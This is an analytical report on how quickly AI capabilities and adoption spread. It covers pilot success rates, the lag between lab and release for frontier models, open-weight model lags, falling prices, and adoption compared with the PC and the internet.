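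Anyone who waited for these standards before expecting agents in real use would have been late, but the standards could still help forecast heavier use. A bank may let an agent summarise its reports today but want a reliable way to check who authorised the agent before letting it move customers' money. If many firms want the same, a finished identity standard that competing suppliers build into their products would be a reason to expect agents to do more of that work. The four older cases don't reliably show how many years after the standard this would happen.

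## Do pilot deployments predict wide use?

A pilot is closer to wide use than a patent or a standard, because people are already trying the technology on real work. But nobody has yet shown how often AI pilots lead to wide use, or how soon. Published failure rates run from about a third to 95%, mostly because researchers count different things as success. The best recent comparison suggests that pilot rates are a weak guide to wide use. In 2025, fairly similar shares of large and smaller organisations were trying out AI agents, but a year later only the large ones had scaled them up further.

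### Trial, production, scaling and return

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up four stages. In a trial, a few people test a tool for a limited time. In production, the tool does regular work for real users. Scaling means extending it to more teams or departments. A measured return is a gain in profit or a cut in costs compared with the old way of working.

Organisations don't always go through these stages in order. A small firm may skip the trial and let its staff use a chatbot, and a pilot can save money without spreading beyond one office. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that a team can also run AI in production while most of the company has changed nothing.

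McKinsey's annual survey shows how much the choice of stage matters. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, collected answers from 1,719 people in May and June 2026. We can get four very different failure rates from this one survey:

| What counts as success | Share that succeeded | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use of AI in at least one business function | 89% | 11% |
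| Scaling AI across the organisation (among those using it) | 44% | 56% |
| Any contribution to earnings before interest and taxes | 37% | 63% |
| At least 5% of those earnings, and a "significant" impact | About 6% | About 94% |

Someone could use the last row to write that 94% of corporate AI fails, even though none of the rows counts projects.

Survey results on returns also differ. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. While 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years, so at most about one in seven firms using AI saw an effect. By contrast, half of adopters in a British government survey reported a productivity increase (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey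 finds*).

Both results could be right. The British firms described their gains as modest, and a modest gain for a few employees may be too small for an executive to notice across the whole firm. Executives in the four-country survey used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

### How long do firms take to decide?

In the first of two British government surveys of businesses about AI, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. *AI Adoption Research*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that 71% of 645 adopters had considered AI for about a year before deciding to deploy it. Another 11% said two years, 5% said three or more, and 12% didn't know.

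This is a rough measure. Firms answered to the nearest year and the shortest answer recorded was one year, so a firm that took four months may be in the same group as one that took 14 months. The figure also leaves out the time needed to get a system working after the decision. It excludes firms that were still deciding, so it is probably too short, like the measured lags of other recent technologies.

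The survey also counted a firm as using AI if it was only piloting it. Of the firms using text-generation tools, 15% were still piloting them and 60% had started live use within the past year. We can use these figures to estimate how long a pilot lasted. For every 100 of these firms, about five started live use each month and 15 were in a pilot. If every firm piloted first and every pilot succeeded, the average pilot lasted three months. If half succeeded, firms must have started ten pilots a month, so the average pilot lasted about six weeks. If only one in 20 succeeded, firms started 100 a month, and the average pilot lasted less than five days.

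A success rate of one in 20 is therefore hard to believe for these tools, unless most firms skipped the pilot. Many may have. DSIT found that micro and small businesses often tried AI informally, by trial and error, and 71% of the firms using text tools had bought them ready-made.

*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) reports the second wave of a survey, based on 3,503 telephone interviews held between 7 January and 21 April 2026 and 50 longer follow-up interviews. Comparing the two waves gives a simple test of whether firms' plans predict adoption. In 2025, 16% of businesses used AI and another 5% planned to. If all the planners and no other businesses had adopted it, the share would have risen to 21%, but it rose to 32%.

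So if the two samples are comparable, at least 11 of the 16 percentage points of growth, about two-thirds, came from businesses that had no plans to adopt AI a year earlier. If some of the 2025 users had stopped using AI, even more of the growth came from firms without plans. A forecaster who tracked only firms with plans would have missed most of the growth.

### Who moved from trying agents to scaling them?

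Agents are a better test of pilots than chatbots, because a company usually has to connect them to its own systems before they are much use. Tinkoff and colleagues asked how far organisations had got with agents in both 2025 and 2026. In this table, "trying" combines those that were experimenting with those that were piloting:

| Annual revenue | Trying agents, 2025 | Scaling agents, 2025 | Trying agents, 2026 | Scaling agents, 2026 |
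|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 43% | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Less than $1 billion | 37% | About 22% | 37% | 22% |

If the same large organisations had answered in both years and none had moved back to an earlier stage, between 23% and 30% of those trying agents in 2025 would have started scaling them within a year. The share scaling agents rose by 13 points. At most three of those points could have come from organisations that weren't using agents in 2025, so at least ten would have come from the 43% that were trying them.

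The same reasoning gives a rate close to zero for the smaller organisations, although nearly as many of them had been trying agents. The share of organisations running trials in 2025 would therefore have been a poor guide to growth in 2026. Some smaller organisations may have started scaling while others gave up, which would leave the total unchanged. Yearly totals can't show whether this happened. Tinkoff and colleagues also let respondents judge whether their organisation was scaling.

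McKinsey's totals also count an organisation as "scaling" agents if it is doing so in just one business function. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put agent deployment in 2025 in single digits for nearly every function, which is compatible with McKinsey's higher totals. If 5% of companies scale agents in each of ten functions, the share scaling them in at least one could be anything from 5%, if the same companies do so in every function, to 50%, if no company does so in more than one. The AI Index isn't independent confirmation of McKinsey's results. Its figure for overall AI use, 88% of organisations, is the same as McKinsey's for 2025, and it has long relied on McKinsey's surveys for this topic.

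By mid-2026, IT was the function in which the most respondents reported scaling agents, at 12%. Even at large companies, then, agents had often spread through one or two departments rather than the whole organisation.

### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

The best-known figure on AI pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) summarised the report as showing that 95% of businesses had seen no measurable return on generative AI. But the sentence it quotes from NANDA is that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value". A pilot that saves $200,000 a year has a measurable return but would not be in that 5%.

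The NANDA researchers worked from January to June 2025. According to Virtualization Review (2025), they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, held 52 structured interviews with people from different organisations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune (2025) instead reported 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. By either account, the researchers didn't draw a random sample of companies or pilots.

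The 5% appears in a chart of how many organisations reached each stage:

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Implemented, as a share of those that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The last column, which is not in NANDA's chart, assumes that the other percentages are all shares of the same group of organisations, as the report's summary implies. If so, a quarter of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool succeeded, compared with four out of five for general-purpose tools. The famous 95% then includes organisations that never ran a pilot.

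Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the chart doesn't show the sample sizes or how the samples are related, so we can't be certain of this reading. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, 5% is fewer than three organisations, and with sampling error the true share could be from about 1% to 16%.

BigDATAwire also criticises the definition of success, because NANDA counted a pilot without sustained profit gains as a failure even if it was useful in other ways. According to the same NANDA report, about 67% of projects built with an outside partner reached deployment, compared with 33% of those built in-house. These rates are compatible with a 5% success rate only if most of the deployed tools then failed to raise profits enough to count as successes.

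A six-month study is also too short to follow many pilots from their start to a return. Suppose that of 100 pilots, 20 have reached production, 30 have ended without reaching it and 50 are still running. The success rate is 20% if we count every pilot and 40% if we exclude those still running, and the final rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

NANDA's evidence does support the weaker claim that large measurable profits from generative AI were rare in mid-2025. McKinsey's 6% and the four-country survey of executives also support this claim. But use was spreading quickly without pilots. The NANDA researchers found that workers at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription.

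### Why failed pilots can go with fast diffusion

Even an accurate failure rate for pilots wouldn't be a failure rate for companies, because a company can try again. Suppose 100 companies each start four cheap pilots a year. Models improve, so the chance that a pilot works rises from 10% in the first year to 15% in the second and 20% in the third:

| Year | Pilots that fail that year | Companies with at least one success so far |
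|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 34% |
| 2 | 85% | 66% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% |

After three years, 85% of the 1,200 pilots have failed, but 86% of the companies have AI in production. If each company had instead run a single expensive pilot in those three years, with a 50% chance of success, the failure rate would be much lower, but only half of the companies would have a working system. If each pilot's chance of success had stayed at 5% throughout, 46% of companies running four pilots a year would still have had at least one success.

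The example assumes that each pilot succeeds or fails independently. If a company's pilots all fail for the same reason, such as disorganised records, running more of them won't help until the company fixes that problem. One successful pilot also doesn't amount to wide use within the company, as McKinsey's figures for individual functions show.

A forecaster needs to know how many pilots companies start, what each one costs and whether they try again, as well as how many succeed. A month's subscription to a chatbot costs very little, but a robot trial requires equipment, floor space and safety checks, so companies can afford fewer attempts.

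### A humanoid robot at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory video because the robot worked in a real factory.

A robot at that level would still be awkward to work with. If it handles one part every 30 seconds, it handles 960 in an eight-hour shift and gets about 38 wrong. If a person needs two minutes to sort out each mistake, the robot takes up more than an hour of somebody's time per shift. Dropping a part on a packing table is a small nuisance, but a dropped part that stops the line could cost far more than the robot saves.

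We can't tell from a success rate alone how fast the robot worked, how often people stepped in, or how well it would handle unfamiliar parts. The number of attempts also matters. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, while with 4,800 in 5,000 it would be within about half a percentage point of 96%.

Mercedes-Benz would also have to compare the humanoid's cost per part with a worker's and a conventional industrial robot's. Conventional robots are already common in car factories, and Stanford HAI reports that worldwide installations were flat in 2024. This was also not the company's first humanoid trial. It had agreed in March 2024 to try out humanoids made by the American company Apptronik, and the result announced 32 months later was still a proof of concept. An order for several hundred robots after a trial would be a much better sign of wide use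 than another trial with a higher score.

### Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson shows that a high score can mean little. Watson became famous in 2011 when it won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then developed versions to help doctors choose cancer treatments. In 2018 Somashekhar and colleagues compared the recommendations of one version, Watson for Oncology, with those of a panel of cancer specialists at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. The two agreed in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, but a case counted as agreement if the panel's choice was among the treatments Watson either recommended or listed for consideration.

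Watson for Oncology never became a routine part of cancer care, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. The 93% figure is how often Watson agreed with specialists, but a hospital that already has good specialists gains little from a system that agrees with them. To justify buying it, the hospital would need evidence that patients did better or that doctors saved time.

A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas didn't get past the pilot stage, and the tool never went into clinical use. University of Texas auditors found in 2016 that the center had spent more than $62 million on the project. The center had meanwhile moved to a new patient records system that the Watson tool didn't work with.

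Counting pilots can lead forecasters to overestimate how soon a technology will be widely used. In the mid-2010s, pilots of AI for choosing cancer treatments had famous hospitals, a large supplier and plenty of money behind them, and an observer could easily have concluded that such systems would soon be used everywhere. Press coverage makes this mistake more likely, because companies are much more eager to announce new pilots than to report that one has ended.

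### What data would make pilots useful?

Above all, researchers would need to follow the same projects over time. They would list each pilot when it starts and record the task, the model, the cost, the number of users and what the company would count as success. They would then check every project, including the abandoned ones, at regular points such as 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. If a company dropped a pilot and tried again with a better model, the researchers would link the two attempts.

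With such records, researchers could use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. It treats a pilot that is still running as unfinished rather than failed. It would estimate the chance that each kind of project reaches production within one, two or three years. Researchers would also have to measure how much people used each tool after the pilot.

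The forecasts would then have to beat a simple extension of the current trend in use. They are most likely to beat it for agents and robots that companies can't easily deploy without a trial. So many people start using chatbots without a trial that the current trend is probably the better guide for them.

DSIT could make a modest start by calling back the firms it has already interviewed. About 90 of them were piloting text-generation tools in early 2025. If all 90 answered, DSIT could estimate the share that had moved to regular use to within about ten percentage points. Only about nine firms were piloting agents, which is far too few for a reliable estimate of the technology forecasters would most like to know about.

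## How long does a frontier AI capability stay in the lab before release?

In four prominent cases from 2025 and 2026, paying customers could use a new frontier capability about one to seven months after its developer first used or announced it, though only one of the four cases has a firm start date. Models that anyone can download trail the best public models by roughly another four to seven months. Both lags are far shorter than the decades that earlier computing technologies took to reach wide use.

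A capability usually leaves the lab in four steps. The developer gets it working internally, gives limited access to chosen partners, and then makes a general release, in which anybody can sign up and pay. The release lag ends at this third step. Later the capability appears in a cheap model or an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that other people can run it.

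### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a firm date for the start of internal use. Anthropic's staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general release on 9 June. The lag was therefore 1.4 months from internal use to limited access and another 2.1 to general release, or 3.5 months in all.

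Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic describes as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. The 3.5 months are therefore the time until the public could buy a model about as good as Mythos Preview, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know.

Fable 5's release in June gave the public Mythos-level coding, but not the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions never trigger the classifiers. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

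On 12 June, after both new models had been released, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The lag from lab to release is 4.2 months if counted to 1 July.

On 16 July, 4.7 months after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Kimi K3 was at best a partial match for Fable 5, which it beat on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

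### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. About 10% of the human contestants won gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*.

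OpenAI said in its announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, that it would release nothing this good at mathematics "for several months". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "many months" in a post quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Both had warned that GPT-5, which came out less than three weeks later, would be weaker at mathematics. Someone who judged OpenAI's internal progress by its newest product would have underestimated that progress.

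Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI. On 1 August it gave its gold-level system to a small group of mathematicians and sold subscribers a faster version that reached only bronze level in Google's tests. By February 2026 subscribers could use a newer version that Google rated at gold level on the same problems. Seven months is an upper limit on the lag, because an earlier public model may have reached gold level without anyone advertising it.

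An open-weight model reached the same score sooner. In November 2025, 4.3 months after OpenAI's announcement, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved five of the six problems by DeepSeek's own grading. The four steps therefore don't always come in order. This is weaker evidence than a result on fresh problems, because the problems and their solutions had been online since July.

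### The unit distance model and what followed

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which held that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only barely faster than n. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model but didn't give its name, internal start date or release plan. Quanta Magazine confirms that the public couldn't use it.

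OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, entered a limited preview with roughly twenty partners on 26 June, according to Tosea's *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra & Luna*, and the general release followed about two weeks later. OpenAI timed a proof by Sol of the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than fifty years, to coincide with the general release. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the prompt, which included telling the model not to give up. So about seven weeks after the unit distance result, anybody with a paid account could use a model capable of settling a famous open problem, though this doesn't show whether Sol could have solved the unit distance problem.

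At the start of August, OpenAI reported that Astra, another unreleased model, had solved ten open problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom ranked these results above the May proof, which he had helped to check. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's promise to extend access to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days".

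If Sol was the first public match for the unit distance model, the release lag was 1.7 months. If the match had to wait for Astra, it was about 3.5. These are the four cases together, with each interval in months from the start date:

| Capability | Start date | Limited access | General release | Open-weight model | Certainty of start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 19 July 2025 | 0.4 | At most 7 | 4.3 | Announcement only |
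| Mythos-level coding | 24 February 2026 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 4.7 (partial match) | Firm |
| Unit distance proof | 20 May 2026 | 1.2 to 3.5 | 1.7 to 3.5 | Unknown | Announcement only |
| Astra's ten proofs | 1 August 2026 | 1.1 | Just over 1 | Unknown | Announcement only |

Measuring the lag from an announcement understates it. Researchers had already turned Astra's ten solutions into papers by the time OpenAI announced them, so the model must have been working for some time before August. The unannounced period could last months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and told the public almost nothing about it until its release seven months later, in March 2023.

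The choice of cases, however, probably makes the typical lag look longer than it is. Developers announced these results early because they were striking or, with Mythos Preview, dangerous. They have less reason to delay releasing a routine improvement. With so few internal dates available, nobody outside the labs can say what the typical lag is or whether it is growing.

Even so, these lags are short enough to be useful. A forecaster can use what the labs announce this winter as a starting point for predicting what people will be able to buy next summer, but not how many people will use it.

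### What holds a model back

Building protections seems to take longer than testing the model. Anthropic's first review of Mythos Preview took a day, but in the month before it launched Fable 5, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. It also ran an outside bug bounty in which more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour).

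OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Those rules required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before release. The company's *Safety overview* lists stricter isolation of the model and stronger protections against harmful cyber actions among the changes. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the pause also covered future versions of Astra, so one incident can delay several releases.

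Governments now also delay releases. The export controls made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI limited Sol's preview at the US government's direction, though The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* reports that the company objected to the arrangement. Anthropic has since promised US agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. This may add little time if the agencies test a model while its developer is still testing it, but the release lag will grow if they start afterwards.

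The cost of serving a model to everyone who wants it can also limit its release. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5, so it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for use until it had enough capacity. For some capabilities, cost was not the obstacle. OpenAI estimated that the computing for Astra's ten proofs would cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices, or $200 each. Astra's own prices were 1.7 to 2 times as high, which would still make the total less than $4,000.

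### What hurries it out

Competition is the obvious pressure to release early, because a developer that holds back a finished model risks losing customers to rivals. Techzine noted that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out in the same week as Sol's general release. But the labs don't publish their reasons for choosing a launch date, so the timing only suggests that competition played a part.

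The labs also already have users, so OpenAI could put Sol straight into ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers. But this general release left out free users, who got Terra, a smaller model in the same family. A forecaster interested in the whole public should therefore date Sol's arrival later than one interested only in paying customers.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

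The most careful general estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores from many benchmarks into one capabilities index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which that day's best open-weight model would have matched the best model of any kind. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

"Matched" is defined generously here. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score must exceed the older model's, the lag rises to six months. Noisier data also tend to shorten the lag under the 5% rule, because a model with an uncertain score is more likely to reach the 5% threshold.

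Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Kimi's uncertainty range runs from about 148 to 159, so its true score could match or exceed Gemini's.

Epoch also measured the gap in points, and found 8 on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. We can convert this into time, because the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's trend estimate:

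8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The interval becomes 6 to 9 months, so 6 or 7 months is a safer estimate than 4 for when an open-weight model is really as good.

Results for particular skills mostly agree. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, on cybersecurity. It performed like a closed model from February on narrow tasks, but like one from the previous November on longer exercises with many steps. The later estimates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings:

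| What the researchers measured | Published | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, generous rule | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General index, stricter rule | May 2026 | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether open-weight models are catching up. The cybersecurity gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in earlier tests. But on the general index, the lag in 2026 was slightly longer than the three-month average Epoch AI found for January 2023 to October 2025.

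All these measurements start when a closed model becomes available for outside testing, so they leave out the time its developer has it before then. Adding that release lag, which was 3.5 months in the Mythos case, to an open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months gives an estimate of 7.5 to 10.5 months for the whole path from lab to download.

This matters most for capabilities that companies restrict. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Starting from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, which Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do in April. Still, within seven months, a downloadable model had part of the capability that Anthropic had kept from the public.

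### Equal scores, unequal use

Open-weight models may trail closed models by more in practice than on benchmarks. Epoch cites evidence that they do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, calls them strong but less robust with long documents, and its author has to restart them more often during agent work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

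AISI found that open-weight models lagged by about four months on narrow tasks and seven months on long ones. A company that wants a model to sort customer emails might therefore be able to switch to an open-weight one fairly soon, while a company that wants an agent to work unattended all day should expect to wait longer.

### From the data centre to a home computer

A model that people can download may still be too large to run on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is 70 times the upper limit of 40 billion for the home-computer models that Epoch studied in August 2025.

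Epoch compared models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any size on four measures, including a test of graduate-level science and a ranking by user votes. A card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of the study on Longterm Wiki. Epoch warned that developers are especially likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The estimate predates Mythos-class models, whose main strength is long tasks that these four measures hardly test.

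### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Most people will never run a model at home, so price matters more to them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of reaching a given benchmark score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or software engineering. For frontier models, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The study attributes the drop to economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms.

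An earlier estimate by Epoch AI used the price per token, the small chunk of text that developers charge by. For equal performance, that price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, though the rate differed a lot between tasks. The price of completing a benchmark is a better measure for customers, because a model with half the price per token costs more to use if it needs three times as many tokens.

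We can use these rates for a rough forecast. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 at $50 per million tokens of output. The price of that level of performance would reach $5 in June 2027 if it fell tenfold a year, or around November 2027 if it fell fivefold a year. Both dates assume that a trend measured on older models continues for this one, and that equal benchmark scores mean equally useful work.

Prices also fall unevenly. On 30 July 2026, about three weeks after GPT-5.6's general release, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the smallest model in the family, by 80% and that of Terra by 20%, according to release notes copied by Tabbit. Luna's output price fell from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens.

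Customers who always want the best model see no such decline. Sol cost $30 per million output tokens in July, and Astra cost $50 in September. Forecasts of cheap AI therefore have to specify the level of performance, because last year's best model may now cost a fifth as much as it did, even though this year's costs more than the one it replaced.

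## How fast are people and firms taking up AI, compared with the PC and the internet?

By May 2026, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. The internet took about eight years to reach that share after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer took about 19 years after the launch of the IBM PC. Most AI users still don't use it every day. Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about 20% to nearly 90%.

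### Three technologies at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared the three technologies by counting years from each technology's first mass-market product. They chose the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022.

Their AI figures come from an online survey of American adults under 65, with about 5,000 responses in August 2024. A commercial company recruits the respondents, so they aren't a random sample. The economists set quotas for characteristics such as age, education and income, then weighted the answers to match official statistics. They also copied the wording of the government's old computer surveys as closely as they could, changing "Do you use a computer for your job?" to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

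Bick and colleagues' sample doesn't seem to be badly skewed, although people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than everyone else. A Pew Research Center survey in February 2024, which recruited people by postal address, implied that about 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. Six months later, Bick and colleagues found 28.5% using it.

In that first survey, 39.4% of adults used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the PC 20% after three, the earliest point with data. AI's lead over the PC came mostly from use outside work. About a third of adults used AI outside their jobs, while only about 5% had used a PC at home in 1984. Use at work was much closer, at 28% for AI after two years and 25% for the PC after three.

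Bick, Blandin and Deming have since revised these numbers upwards. Their data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, now puts adoption at 44.6% in August 2024. The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described AI and the PC as spreading at similar rates at work, but the journal version concludes that AI has spread faster. A five-point revision equals about six months of growth, so it matters to anyone estimating when adoption crosses a threshold.

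In the revised series, the share of adults using AI passed half in the spring of 2025. It rose about ten points in a year, from 51.9% that May to 61.8% the next, with no clear slowdown yet. With 5,000 respondents, sampling error alone is about 1.4 points either way, so a quarterly change of less than two points could easily be noise.

### How much of the lead depends on the start date?

ChatGPT is a late starting point for AI. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Google researchers had introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind both, in June 2017. The table shows how AI's lead changes if we count from those dates but keep the same starting dates for the internet and the PC. I estimated the figures for the older technologies by drawing straight lines between the points Bick and colleagues report.

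| AI counted from | Age in May 2026 | AI | Internet at that age | PC at that age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 3.5 years | 62% | 32% | 21% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 6 years | 62% | 52% | 28% |
| Transformer paper, 2017 | 8.9 years | 62% | 63% | 35% |

Counting from GPT-3 cuts AI's lead over the internet from 30 percentage points to 10. The lead could be as small as two points, because US Census surveys, a second source of internet data, show adoption already at about 60% by year six. Counting from the transformer removes the lead over the internet. The lead over the PC falls from 41 points to 27, which is still large.

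But this isn't a fair comparison. It counts AI from a research paper and the internet from the start of commercial traffic, by which time the basic technology was more than ten years old. If AI's clock starts in the laboratory, the others should too:

| Clock starts at | AI | Internet | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mass-market product | 3.5 years (ChatGPT) | About 8 (1995) | About 19 (IBM PC) |
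| Early technical version | 9 years (transformer) | About 20 (TCP/IP, 1983) | About 27 (first microprocessor computer, 1973) |

The table shows how many years each technology took to reach 62% of users. In both rows, AI took a little less than half as long as the internet. So AI is still faster if we count from an earlier start date, as long as we move the start dates back for all the technologies.

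The transformer may not be AI's equivalent of TCP/IP. Counting AI from Bengio's neural language model of 2003 instead gives a lag of 23 years, slightly longer than the internet's 20 years from TCP/IP. If the internet is also counted from an earlier version, the ARPANET of 1969, its lag is 34 years. AI is faster whenever early versions are matched in this way, but the size of its lead depends on a judgement about which ones match.

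### How many people use AI now?

Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53% "population-level adoption" within three years. This figure comes from the same survey of American adults under 65, whose four waves in 2025 average 52.6%, so it is neither a global estimate nor independent confirmation of the figure from Bick and colleagues. By May 2026, use had already risen nine points above the Stanford figure.

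Other US surveys give somewhat different figures. Verasight found that 64% of adults had used AI tools in the past month in the winter of 2025–26. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), put chatbot use at 49%, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Pew's survey includes people over 65, who use chatbots much less, and "AI tools" covers more than chatbots.

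Even these surveys may miss people who use AI without choosing to. EMARKETER reports that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Whether to count them as AI users is partly a matter of judgment. If they count, one company can add millions of adopters overnight by changing its search page.

The companies' own user counts cover the whole world. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* reports 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 800 million in October. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the total at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

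The last figure may not be for ChatGPT alone. When OpenAI passed a billion users earlier in 2026, CTV News noted that the count covered all its AI products, including the coding tool Codex. Percentage growth in weekly users has also slowed, from 60% in about six months of 2025 to 50% over the following year. If each user is a separate person, OpenAI's 1.2 billion users are about one in seven people worldwide.

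Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. We can't add the two products' totals, because many people use both. We also can't compare them directly, because Google's total includes people who open Gemini only once a month, who would usually be missing from a weekly count.

CTV News also says that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, which would make OpenAI's rise look only moderately faster. That figure is right if counted from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, but it took more than eight years from its launch at Harvard in 2004.

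### Why do estimates for firms range from 20% to 90%?

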